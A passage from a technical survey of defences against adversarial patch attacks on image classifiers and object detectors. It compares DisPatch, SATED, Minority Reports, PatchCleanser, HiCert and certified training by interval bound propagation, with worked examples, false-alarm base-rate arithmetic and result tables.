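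3. Put the two sets of filled cells together. The result, x̃, contains no pixels from the original image x.
4. Calculate how far each pixel's colour in x̃ is from its colour in x, and smooth the resulting map.
5. Use k-means clustering to divide the pixels into a group that changed a little and a group that changed a lot. The mask A is 1 for the second group and 0 for the first.
6. Output A ⊙ x̃ + (1 − A) ⊙ x, which keeps the original pixels wherever they changed little.

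DisPatch assumes that ordinary content looks nearly the same after the diffusion model regenerates it and that a patch doesn't. For this to work, the diffusion model should be trained on images like the object detector's training images, and in the tests both were trained on COCO. The second step is also weaker when the patch is larger than one cell, because about half of the patch is still visible each time the model fills in the rest. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that patch-like patterns sometimes survive, but report that these patterns no longer work as attacks.

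The next table compares DisPatch with other defences. The first two columns give average mAP@0.5 on the INRIA photographs of people, for YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR. The last column gives the average success rate of untargeted appearing attacks on APRICOT, for Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, where lower is better.

| Defence | Clean | Hiding attacks | Appearing attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
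| None | 93.9 | 68.6 | 42.4% |
| *Segment and Complete* | 92.4 | 70.1 | 41.1% |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 83.4 | 33.7% |
| PAD | 93.9 | 87.2 | 33.8% |
| NutNet | 94.3 | 81.2 | 25.0% |
| DisPatch | 95.1 | 89.3 | 24.8% |

DisPatch was the only defence near the top against both kinds of attack. It differs from the others in both how it finds regions and how it fills them, so the table can't separate the two effects. Its score on clean images was higher than with no defence at all, which Ma and colleagues attribute to regeneration making images more like COCO. The higher score could be another case of added evidence. The share of people found on clean images, averaged over several IoU thresholds, fell from 71.8% to 70.5%.

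Using 50 denoising steps instead of 5 preserved more detail but didn't improve detection. Under one attack, YOLOv3's mAP was 90.1 with 50 steps and 90.3 with 5. Cell size mattered much more. With 32×32-pixel cells, the model sometimes erased small objects completely, and with 8×8 cells it had too little context and left a visible checkerboard. The smaller cells cut YOLOv3's mAP on clean images from 93.4 to 87.5.

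### Defences that always change something

The clustering step in DisPatch produces two groups for practically any image. When each pixel has a single number, clustering amounts to setting a threshold halfway between the two group averages. If the patch pixels in an image changed by 0.35 on average and the rest by 0.05, the threshold is 0.20. In a clean image where the averages are 0.09 and 0.03, the threshold is 0.06, and DisPatch replaces every pixel above it. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the replacement resembles the original.

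Hayes's saliency method, digital watermarking, also acts on every image, but it removes content without regenerating it. Chiang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against a 5×5 patch from an attack that was not designed to counter the defence.

| Images | No defence | Digital watermarking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 66.5% | 45.3% |
| Attacked | 0.4% | 59.3% |

The defended classifier was 14 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. As in the ImageNet test by Naseer and colleagues, the patch draws attention away from the object. Chiang and colleagues point out that the method always removes a region, so without a patch it removes part of the object. With a 2×2 patch on CIFAR-10, accuracy was higher on clean images (47.1%) than on attacked ones (43.3%), perhaps because such a small patch doesn't always draw attention away from the object.

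On these figures, the defence raises overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of images carry a 5×5 patch. If the share of attacked images is p, accuracy in percent is 66.5 − 66.1p without the defence and 45.3 + 14.0p with it. If the attacker takes the defence into account, accuracy under attack is only 15.6%, and the break-even share rises to 58%.

### Measuring innocent regions

Most defences that search for a patch also mark some areas without one, and an object detector's scores may not reflect these errors. In the tests by Jing and colleagues, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 97.1 on clean images without a defence and 97.0 with either PAD or NutNet. Yet both defences marked large patch-free areas in attacked images. Published examples of such errors include marked faces and shop windows. An object detector can still find a person whose face is hidden, but someone trying to identify that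 person can't use the image.

Jing and colleagues therefore propose six measures of how well a mask fits the patches. Two of them count false alarms:

- The false pixel ratio is ΣFP / Σ(TP + FP), the share of all marked pixels that lie outside a patch.
- The false image ratio is the share of images in which FP is more than a tenth of TP.

Another two metrics measure the share of patches found and how much of each found patch the mask covers. The last two are IoU and precision, both averaged over images.

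The false image ratio is strict. In the running example, a mask that covers all 1,024 pixels of the patch fails if it also marks 103 pixels outside the patch, about 0.2% of the rest of the image. If the mask misses the patch completely, it fails if it marks even one pixel.

The next table covers two of the patches used to test SATED. Each cell gives the false pixel ratio followed by the false image ratio.

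| Region detector | Ivysaur | Flower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Segment and Complete* | 7.0% / 6.25% | 3.4% / 5.90% |
| Jedi | 75.4% / 13.89% | 80.1% / 14.58% |
| PAD | 56.9% / 88.19% | 61.5% / 87.50% |
| NutNet | 69.1% / 99.65% | 63.6% / 99.65% |
| SATED | 3.7% / 4.86% | 1.4% / 1.04% |

The percentages are consistent with the 288 test photographs in the INRIA set. NutNet marked noticeable areas outside the patch in 287 of them under each attack, while SATED did so in 14 and 3 respectively. *Segment and Complete* also has low false-alarm figures, but only because it marked so little. It found less than 5% of these patches, and its false-alarm figures can't be interpreted without that detection rate.

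Jing and colleagues credit SATED's precision partly to the step in which the language model reconsiders anything that fits the scene. Removing that step raised the false pixel ratio for all four patches tested, with the largest increase from 2.5% to 6.7%. It had a smaller effect on the number of images with noticeable false marks, which rose from 14 to 15 for the Ivysaur patch and from 1 to 5 for the patch that changed most.

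NutNet's 99.65% may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because the ratio doesn't reflect how much of each image is affected. Ma and colleagues measured the mean squared change to unpatched pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It was 0.0011 for NutNet, 0.0024 for DisPatch and 0.0066 for PAD. Painting a mid-grey pixel black is a squared change of 0.25, so NutNet's average is equivalent to blacking out about 0.4% of the unpatched area. The two papers did not use all the same patches, but their results are compatible, since NutNet seems to make small mistakes in almost every image.

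The table has no false alarm rates for clean images, because every image in that test contained a patch. The false pixel ratio isn't useful for clean images because every marked pixel is false, so the ratio is 100% whether the defence marks one pixel or half the image.

### When attacks are rare

For a defence that raises alarms, the operator needs to know how many of them are real. This depends on how common attacks are as well as on the quality of the defence. If a share π of images is attacked, the defence catches a share r of the attacks, and it flags a share f of clean images, then

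share of alarms that are real = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose one image in 10,000 is attacked, and the defence catches 95% of attacks but also flags 2% of clean images. Out of a million images, 100 are attacked and 999,900 are clean. The defence raises 95 real alarms and 19,998 false ones, so only about 0.5% of alarms are real. An operator would check about 210 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the defence could flag only about one clean image in 10,500.

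The rates in this example are realistic. On average, the first stage of Jujutsu caught 95.9% of attacks and flagged 3.3% of clean images. A second check fills in the suspect region and cancels the alarm if the label stays the same, since removing a region without a patch often leaves the label unchanged. With the whole region filled in, this check reduced false alarms to 0.7% of clean images and still caught 95.9% of attacks. But if one image in 10,000 were attacked, only about one alarm in 75 would be real, even after this improvement. Some certified methods raise far more false alarms. One setting of HiCert flags 48.6% of correctly labelled clean images.

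Published scores can hide the problem because attacks make up so much of the test sets. *Fight Fire with Fire* uses the F1 score, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is the share of attacks caught. Its tests drew on 8,760 attacked images and 6,071 clean ones. The defence in the example would have an F1 score of 0.97 on that mixture, but only 0.009 if one image in 10,000 were attacked.

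### Matching the response to the cost of errors

At these rates, an alarm is worth having only if catching an attack prevents more than about 210 times the harm that a false alarm causes. A door lock that uses face recognition could meet that condition, because a false alarm makes a guard check someone's badge, while a missed attack could let an intruder in. Rejecting the image is a good choice there, especially as a generator can't be trusted to fill in a particular person's face. It is a poor choice for a car that would hand control to the driver at every false alarm, because a 2% false alarm rate would mean a handover on one image in fifty. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could also set off the alarm on purpose.

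Repairing the image lets the system keep working, but a false alarm can still cause an error. In the example, the defence would repair 19,998 clean images to deal with 95 attacks. If more than one in 210 of those repairs made a correct answer wrong, the defence would cause more errors than it prevented. Saliuitl made 0.7% of correct labels wrong in its single-patch test on ImageNet, which was one of the better results. At that rate, it would cause thousands of new errors in a million images while reversing about 89 attacks. The repair would be worthwhile only if errors caused by an attacker were much more harmful than random ones. This may well be true of a hidden pedestrian or a changed stop sign, because the attacker can choose the worst moment.

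The choice between covering and filling in depends on how the image will be used. A flat colour is adequate for counting people, and it makes it clear that something is missing. Filling in makes more sense when the model handles gaps badly, as with the traffic signs, or when a black rectangle might be mistaken for an object. If anyone might need the image as evidence, the system should also keep the original.

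Another option is to use the defence only where an attack is more likely. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image, and Ma and colleagues suggest running it on recorded footage, for example when investigators are looking for a suspect and the object detector's output seems unreliable. If one image in 100 in the chosen footage contained a patch, about a third of the alarms would be real, given the same 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate.

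## Detection with a guarantee: covering every place in turn

The region detectors described so far have to recognise a patch by some property, such as high entropy, and an attacker can try to make a patch without it. A defender can avoid relying on such properties by covering every place where a patch could be, in turn. The software moves a blank mask across the image and runs the classifier on each covered copy, or view. If the mask is large enough, at least one view hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker put it and whatever it contains. None of the attacker's pixels remain in that view, so the attacker can't influence its label.

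The defender doesn't know which view hides the patch, but can compare the labels of all the views. On a clean image, the labels usually agree. If a patch fools the model, the view that hides it will usually get a different label from the views that show it. All the results below are for classifiers rather than object detectors.

### A worked example with handwritten digits

McCoyd and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with their Minority Reports defence. In one of their tests, the attacker may put a 5×5 patch on a 28×28 image of a digit. The defence moves a 7×7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time. The square's left edge can be in 28 − 7 + 1 = 22 columns and its top edge in 22 rows, so there are 484 views. The classifier's labels for these views form a 22×22 prediction grid.

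The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so several neighbouring views hide the patch completely. For example, a patch in columns 10 to 14 fits under squares that start at column 8, 9 or 10. The same is true of the rows, so nine views hide the patch, and they form a 3×3 block in the prediction grid. The defence therefore examines all 400 (20 × 20) such blocks. A block votes for a class if all nine of its labels agree, and otherwise abstains. The defence outputs a class if all the votes are for it, and raises an alarm if two or more classes get votes.

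Using single labels would cause more false alarms, because covering one important stroke can change the label of a clean digit. Nine neighbouring views are much less likely to all get the same wrong label.

The guarantee applies to any image for which all 400 blocks vote for the right class, with no abstentions, before an attacker adds a patch.

1. Somewhere in the prediction grid is a block whose nine views all hide the patch.
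2. Those nine views contain exactly the same pixels as before the attack, so the block still votes for the right class.
3. Assume the worst, which is that the attacker controls every other vote. If any of these votes goes to another class, the defence raises an alarm. If none does, the defence outputs the right class.

Therefore, no patch can produce a wrong label without raising an alarm. If even one block position leads to an abstention on the clean image, the certificate is lost, because the attacker might put the patch exactly where that block is and change all the other votes.

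Step 1 needs a small correction near the edge of the image. If all 484 squares lie inside the image, only one hides a patch in the top left corner, so no block is free of that patch. The patch has 24 × 24 = 576 possible positions, and the 400 blocks match the 400 positions at least two pixels from every edge. Letting the square extend up to two pixels past the edge would give 26 × 26 views and 576 blocks, and the proof would then cover every position.

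The full version of the defence is more tolerant of odd results. It averages the classifier's confidence in a class over the nine views, leaving out the lowest value. The block votes for the class if the average reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces more abstentions, and so fewer false alarms but also fewer certificates. The table gives three settings for each dataset, with a 5×5 patch. An image with a false alarm counts as an error in both columns.

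| Dataset and threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, low | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Digits, medium | 99.0% | 75.8% |
| Digits, high | 99.4% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, low | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, high | 92.4% | 43.8% |

The CIFAR-10 model was 92.5% accurate without the defence, so the high threshold barely reduces accuracy on clean images but leaves more than half of them without a certificate. Even that setting beat the certified training of Chiang and colleagues, which reached 47.8% and 30.3%.

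The defence relies on the occlusion training described earlier. McCoyd and colleagues found the defence "extremely ineffective" without it. This makes sense, because a certificate requires good predictions almost everywhere in the grid, and a model unused to grey squares will make mistakes in some places. The training lowered the models' accuracy on whole images by at most 0.3 points.

### The agreement rule

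Moving the square one pixel at a time is impractical for larger images. In the running example, a 34×34 square on a 224×224 image would give 191 × 191 = 36,481 views. Later methods use far fewer masks and mostly do without the 3×3 blocks, because one view that hides the patch is enough for a proof.

Zhou and colleagues describe the rule that most of these methods share. It uses a set of masks such that every allowed patch fits completely inside at least one of them. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an image x, and f(x_M) its label for x when mask M covers part of it.

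- The defence raises an alarm on x if f(x_M) ≠ f(x) for any mask M.
- A test image x with true label y gets a certificate if f(x_M) = y for every mask M.

To prove this, let x' be a patched version of a certified image x, and let M be a mask that hides the patch. The two images differ only under M, so x'_M = x_M and f(x'_M) = f(x_M) = y. If the patch makes the classifier give a wrong label, then f(x') ≠ y, so f(x'_M) ≠ f(x') and the defence raises an alarm.

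This argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how the classifier works. A better attack algorithm therefore can't break it, and the defender can switch to a better classifier without a new proof. The alarm works on live images because it doesn't need the true label. Evaluators do need the true label to certify an image, so they can only certify labelled test images.

The masks can be quite far apart if they are large enough to overlap. *PatchCleanser* gives the formula m = p + s − 1, where m is the width each mask needs, p is the width of the patch and s is the distance between the starting positions of neighbouring masks. With six mask positions in each direction, and so only 36 masks in total, the running example needs s = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Counting columns from 0, the masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at column 50 ends at column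 81, so it fits under the mask that covers columns 33 to 96. However, each mask hides about 8% of the image to deal with a patch that covers 2%, which makes it harder for the classifier to get every view right.

*PatchCensor* also points out that if the rule raises no alarm on a live image, the label matches that of at least one view with no adversarial pixels. That label may still be wrong, and the paper attributes such errors to the classifier rather than the attacker. This is only partly right. The attacker can look for a place to put the patch where the mask that hides it also hides something needed to classify the image correctly.

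Such places seem easy to exploit. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches optimised against the classifier alone, and checked after every step whether the alarm had been raised. For almost every image without a certificate, they found a harmful version with a 32×32 patch that raised no alarm. So on ImageNet, a missing certificate usually means that an attack is possible, rather than that the proof is too cautious. On German traffic signs, the same attack succeeded on only a little over a quarter of the uncertified images.

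### What later methods change

Xiang and Mittal's PatchGuard++ reduces the computation by masking the network's features instead of the image. Each feature depends on a region of only 33×33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a limited number of features. If neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart, for example, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction. The network extracts the features once, and the defence then slides an 8×8 mask over them. Xiang and Mittal estimate that Minority Reports needs about 100 times as much computation as their method. But limiting each feature to a small region makes the network a weaker classifier, with a clean accuracy on ImageNet of about 63% at best.

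PatchGuard++ also ignores any view classified with confidence below a threshold, because a different label given to a covered view with low confidence is often just a mistake. In exchange, it certifies an image only if every view is classified correctly and with confidence above the threshold.

*PatchCensor* applies the agreement rule to vision transformers. It stops the rest of the network from paying attention to some of the image's squares, instead of painting over pixels. With squares of 16×16 pixels, a 32×32 patch can touch three squares in each direction, so each mask removes a 3×3 block. The image has 14×14 squares, which gives 12×12 = 144 masks.

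Transformers tolerate missing squares well, so this method needs less occlusion training than Minority Reports. On ImageNet, *PatchCensor* certified 67.2% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image with an ordinary pre-trained transformer, and 69.4% after further training with squares removed. Such training helped more on traffic signs, where it raised the figure from 40.9% to 70.3%. A sign fills most of its image, so a mask is more likely to cover something important.

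ViP also uses the agreement rule, but with a masked autoencoder, a transformer first trained to reconstruct images with most of their squares missing. ScaleCert compresses the network and looks for signs of an attack in a few important neurons in its early layers. Zhou and colleagues say ScaleCert's guarantee is weaker than the others because its own paper shows that an attack could still defeat the compression step.

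*CrossCert* runs two different certified recovery methods and compares their labels, instead of using the agreement rule. It certifies fewer images than *PatchCensor* or ViP and is much slower, but for some images it can prove that the system will give the right label without raising an alarm. This is useful when an attacker would be satisfied with repeatedly setting off the alarm.

The table gives the certified detection reported for each method on ImageNet with a 2% patch. The adapted version of Minority Reports comes from *PatchCensor*, which replaced the original network with ResNet-50 and used fewer masks.

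| Method | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | 55.4% |
| Minority Reports, adapted | 56.3% |
| *CrossCert* | 64.8% |
| *PatchCensor* | 69.4% |
| ViP | 74.6% |

Much of the progress in this table comes from better classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues used a masked autoencoder in PatchGuard++ and left the threshold at 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 39.0% to 61.4%. They also tested the plain agreement rule with 36 masks on three models. It certified 55.9% of images with ResNet-50, 64.9% with an ordinary vision transformer and 69.3% with a masked autoencoder. The masked autoencoder probably does better because learning to reconstruct missing squares prepares it to classify partly masked images.

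### Two rounds of masks to recover the label

An alarm leaves the user without a label. *PatchCleanser* uses the same set of masks to recover the correct label. When the masked views disagree, the defender can't simply choose the minority label, because an attacker who knows the defence can design the patch so that different views get different wrong labels. The correct label is then one of several minority labels, so the method tests each of them with a second round of masks.

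1. Run the classifier on all 36 views. If every label is the same, output it.
2. Otherwise, note the most common label. For each view with a different label, leave its mask in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn.
3. If all the resulting two-mask views agree with the label being tested, output that label. If they don't, discard it and test the next one.
4. If no label passes the test, output the most common label from the first round.

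If the first mask hides the patch, the second round only covers more of a clean image, so the label should stay the same. If the first mask leaves the patch visible, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label should change.

The method can certify recovery for an image if the classifier gives the right label to the clean image under every possible pair of masks. In that case, none of the three ways of producing an output can give a wrong label:

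- **Everything agrees in the first round.** One of the views hides the patch and so has the right label. If all the labels are the same, they are all right.
- **A minority label passes the test.** One of the second masks hides the patch, so at least one of the two-mask views has the right label. A wrong label therefore can't get unanimous support.
- **The most common label wins by default.** Suppose this label is wrong. Then the view that hides the patch has a minority label, which is right, and all of its two-mask views are right too. The method would have output this label in step 3 and never reached step 4.

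This condition is hard to meet because two 64×64 masks can together hide about 16% of the image. Even so, with a vision transformer, *PatchCleanser* certified recovery for 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for an undefended transformer.

Earlier recovery methods, which had certified at most 26.0%, classified many small pieces of the image separately and counted votes. For example, de-randomised smoothing can divide a 32×32 image into overlapping strips 4 pixels wide, one starting at each column. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 strips. Switching all eight votes from the right class to its nearest rival would cut the right class's lead by 16, so a certificate requires a lead of at least 16. Strips that miss the object contribute little to that lead. *PatchCensor* demonstrated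 this by shrinking CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 20 pixels across and adding a border. Certified accuracy fell from 51.9% to 1.0% for de-randomised smoothing, and from 88.9% to 66.6% for PatchCensor's own alarm, which leaves most of the image visible in every view.

*PatchCleanser* also compared recovery with a Minority Reports alarm that used the same transformer and masks. The alarm certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, 12 points more than recovery, but at a setting with more false alarms. When both systems had a clean accuracy of about 84%, counting false alarms as errors, each certified about 60%. On this evidence, an alarm certifies more images than recovery only if the operator accepts more false alarms.

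Researchers have since extended the two rounds of masks. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply them to a network's intermediate features as well as to the image, to reduce computation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) uses them for classifiers that give an image several labels.

### HiCert and the price of more certificates

The agreement rule can't certify an image if even one view gets the wrong label. HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, can certify some of these images. They noticed that when covering part of a clean image causes a wrong label, the classifier often has low confidence in it. HiCert therefore treats low confidence as a warning sign. With a confidence threshold τ, the rules become

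- raise an alarm on x if any view gets a different label from x, or if any view has confidence below τ;
- certify a test image if every view with a wrong label has confidence below τ.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the classifier mislabels x', a patched version of a certified image x, and let M be a mask that hides the patch. As before, x'_M and x_M are identical, so they get the same label and confidence, and the attacker can't change either. If that label is right, it differs from the wrong label of x', so HiCert raises an alarm. If it is wrong, the certificate ensures that its confidence is below τ, which also triggers an alarm.

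The next table compares the rules on ImageNet, using a masked autoencoder, 36 masks and a 32×32 patch. The model labels 82.5% of clean images correctly. The false alarm rate is the share of these correctly labelled images that trigger an alarm. The last two columns describe clean images that trigger no alarm.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | False alarm rate | Right and unwarned, share of all images | Accuracy of unwarned labels |
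| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchGuard++, 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Agreement rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% | 91.3% |
| HiCert, 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 97.5% |
| HiCert, 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% | 98.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies almost every image that the model labels correctly, but only 42.4% of images are labelled correctly and raise no warning (82.5% × (1 − 0.486)). Across all clean images, including those the model mislabels, HiCert flags about 57%, compared with 24% for the agreement rule.

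At the same threshold, PatchGuard++ certifies 42.4% of images and labels 82.0% correctly without raising an alarm, the reverse of HiCert's figures. The difference comes from the 39.6% of images that the model labels correctly but for which at least one view has low confidence or the wrong label. PatchGuard++ raises no alarm on these images and can't certify them, while HiCert certifies them and raises an alarm on every one. The certificate is genuine in the sense that a patch can't turn the alarm off. But the alarm goes off on these images with or without a patch, so the operator can't use it to tell whether there has been an attack.

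Certified accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare alarms unless papers also report false alarms. Zhou and colleagues note that HiCert with a threshold of 1 would certify every image by raising an alarm on every image. Its certified accuracy, as they define it, would then equal the model's full accuracy of 82.5%, although the system would be useless.

Papers disagree on whether a correctly labelled image that sets off the alarm should count towards clean and certified accuracy. McCoyd and colleagues and Xiang and Mittal leave it out of both, *PatchCensor* leaves it out of certified accuracy only, and Zhou and colleagues can count it in both. On the strictest definition, HiCert at 0.8 would score 42.4% and the agreement rule 69.3% on both measures. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the definition. The definition also affects comparisons with recovery methods such as *PatchCleanser*,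 whose clean accuracy of 83.9% is already that of the whole defended system.

HiCert's extra alarms have some value. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags about 94% of the clean images that the model labels wrongly, compared with 62% for the agreement rule, so a label without a warning is more likely to be right even when nobody is attacking. In the attack with real patches on 500 ImageNet images, HiCert at this threshold also caught every harmful version of 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for the agreement rule.

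A lower threshold seems to be a better trade-off, though. Going from the agreement rule to HiCert at 0.5 certifies another 8.6% of images and loses 7.9% that had been classified correctly without a warning. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 certifies only 4.1% more and loses 19.0%, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 certifies 0.4% more and loses 28.7%. The highest settings make sense only where flagged images are easy to check and a missed attack would do serious harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest a checkpoint where staff inspect flagged people or items more closely.

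The benefit also depends on the classifier. With an ordinary vision transformer, HiCert at 0.8 certified 70.1% of ImageNet images, only about 5 points more than the agreement rule. This model is probably more often confident when a mask makes it predict the wrong label.

HiCert fails on some images even at a threshold of 0.9. One shows a flagpole in front of a church, and its true label is "flagpole". When a mask hides the flag, the classifier labels the image "church" with a confidence of 0.96. Another shows a combination lock, which the classifier labels "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95 when a mask hides the dial. A better classifier would not necessarily help, because the new labels are fair descriptions of the masked images.

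### What the defender has to know in advance

All of these guarantees hold only for patches up to a certain size. The 64×64 masks in the running example cover every 32×32 patch but not every 33×33 patch. A patch in columns 32 to 64 extends one column beyond both the mask that covers columns 0 to 63 and the next mask, which covers columns 33 to 96. If no mask hides the whole patch, the proof does not apply, although the defence may still work.

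A cautious defender can assume a larger patch than they expect, but this makes certificates harder to get. When *PatchCleanser* used masks designed for a 64×64 patch, its certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1% to 46.1%. It was 20.5% with masks for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy was still above 80% with those masks, so overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy far more than clean accuracy.

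The masks must also allow for the patch's shape. A square mask designed for a 22×22 patch doesn't cover a strip 5 pixels high and 100 pixels long, although the strip has about the same area. *PatchCleanser* shows that six rectangles, from 5×224 to 224×5, are enough to cover any rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. The defence then needs a set of masks for each rectangle. On 500 ImageNet images, certified recovery was 49.8% against any such patch, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

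The number of patches also matters. To defend against two patches, each view needs two masks, and *PatchCleanser* must check combinations of four masks to certify recovery. It certified 45.8% of images against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square, which covers the same total area. In a similar test of HiCert on 5,000 images, going from one 1% square to two squares with the same total area reduced certified accuracy only from 82.0% to 80.2%, but raised the false alarm rate from 47.1% to 61.2%.

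The remaining drawback is computation. With 36 masks, the agreement rule and HiCert run the classifier 37 times for each image, once on the whole image and once on each view. *PatchCleanser* usually needs only 36 runs for a clean image, but could need 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 if 35 views went through the second round. The same paper describes a variant that tests the disagreeing views against each other. The variant's worst-case number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks, and it has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy.

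Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must be larger. With four masks, each would have to be 128×128 and hide a third of the image. For HiCert with a masked autoencoder, going from 36 masks to four left the share of certified images almost unchanged and raised the false alarm rate by about 5%. Using fewer masks affects recovery more, because recovery needs the right label under two masks at once. At its fastest reported setting, *PatchCleanser* certified 44.3% of images, compared with about 62% with 36 masks.

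## Certified training, and how it differs from detection

Certified training adjusts the classifier's own weights to resist patches, whereas the covering methods mostly leave the classifier unchanged and check its answers. During training, a program calculates how much any allowed patch could change the class scores, and adjusts the weights to make that worst case less harmful. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, no allowed patch can change the network's label for that image, so the system needs neither masks nor an alarm. Chiang and colleagues used this approach in 2020 for the first certified defence against patches.

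### Carrying an interval through the network

Their method extends interval bound propagation, which other researchers developed for faint changes spread over the whole image. For one patch position, the method works as follows.

1. Give each pixel inside the patch the interval from 0 to 1, which is everything the attacker could put there. For each pixel outside, both ends of the interval equal the real value.
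2. Carry the intervals through each layer. Suppose a layer calculates Wz + b, and its inputs z lie between l and u. The centre of the input interval is μ = (u + l)/2 and its radius is r = (u − l)/2. The outputs then lie between Wμ + b − |W|r and Wμ + b + |W|r, where |W| means the weights without their minus signs.
3. Many networks follow such a layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Apply it to both ends of the interval.
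4. At the last layer, subtract the highest possible score of each wrong class from the lowest possible score of the right class. This gives a margin for each wrong class. If every margin is positive, no patch at this position can change the label.

The program repeats this for every patch position and keeps the smallest margin for each class. A 5×5 patch can occupy 28 × 28 = 784 positions on a 32×32 image.

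For example, a neuron might compute 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.1, where a is a pixel inside the patch and b is a pixel outside it with value 0.6. The input centres are 0.5 and 0.6, and the radii are 0.5 and 0. The output therefore has centre 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2 and radius 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.6. After the ReLU, the interval runs from 0 to 0.6. These bounds are exact, since a = 0 gives the lower end and a = 1 gives the upper end.

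The bounds become loose when a later layer combines several neurons. Suppose a second neuron calculates −0.8a + 0.5b + 0.3. Its interval after the ReLU is also 0 to 0.6, but its output is high when the first neuron's is low. If the next layer adds the two outputs, the interval for the sum is 0 to 1.2, although the real sum is always between 0.4 and 0.6. If this sum were the score of the right class and a rival class had a fixed score of 0.3, the right class would always win. But the calculated margin would be 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the image would get no certificate.

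Training can reduce this looseness. Chiang and colleagues put the worst-case margins into the loss function in place of the ordinary class scores, so the network learns weights for which even this crude arithmetic gives useful bounds. Training is unstable if the intervals start wide, so the researchers start with a width of zero and increase it gradually.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, point out that the final bounds generally don't correspond to any real altered image, because the method bounds each neuron separately. They proved that this kind of training very probably reaches zero error for a wide enough two-layer network if the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. The proof doesn't apply to larger changes, however wide the network is. It also doesn't cover patches, which change a few pixels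 by any amount, but it suggests why training on wide intervals is difficult.

### Results, shortcuts and other shapes

On CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch, the best network of Chiang and colleagues had 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy. The same design reaches about 89% on clean images with ordinary training, so certified training lowered clean accuracy by around 41 points. With a 2×2 patch, the best figures were 65.8% clean accuracy and 51.9% certified accuracy.

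Training this network would have taken almost 15 days if every step had checked all 784 positions, so Chiang and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One checks only a few random positions at each step. The other, guided training, uses a second network to predict the margin at each position and checks positions likely to be among the worst. Both shortcuts apply only to training. The program still checks every position when it certifies a test image, so the proof is just as strong. The table gives results for the 5×5 patch.

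| Network | Positions checked per step | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four convolutional layers | All 784 | 34.0% | 25.0% | 74.4 |
| Four convolutional layers | 10 random | 38.4% | 21.9% | 1.0 |
| Four convolutional layers | 10 guided | 36.1% | 23.0% | 3.9 |
| Larger network | 20 random | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |
| Larger network | 20 guided | 47.6% | 29.6% | 23.8 |

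For the smaller network, checking every position gave the most certificates. The shortcuts were worthwhile because they made it practical to train a larger network, which gained more than the shortcuts lost. Chiang and colleagues say that guided training consistently beats random training by a small margin. Their averages for the smaller networks show this, but random training was slightly better for the large network with 5×5 patches.

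A network trained on squares can also be certified against other shapes, because the program only needs to apply the 0-to-1 interval to a different set of pixels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares of 25 pixels, 30.1% for diamonds, 29.0% for straight lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangle tried. Chiang and colleagues call this transfer surprisingly good. Transfer was weaker on handwritten digits, where certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines.

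They doubted that the method would scale to ImageNet in its current form. The 224×224 image in the running example has 37,249 patch positions, compared with 784, and a useful classifier for 1,000 classes is also much larger. A later paper, *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), describes the training as extremely computationally intensive and the method as inapplicable to high-resolution images.

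### Limiting how much of the network a patch can reach

Later methods got much better results by restricting how much of the image each part of the network can use. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) describes BagCert, a convolutional network in which each output depends on only a small square of the image. At each position, the network gives every class a vote of 0 or 1, and it predicts the class with the most votes. Because no vote can exceed 1, a patch cannot decide the result with one enormous score.

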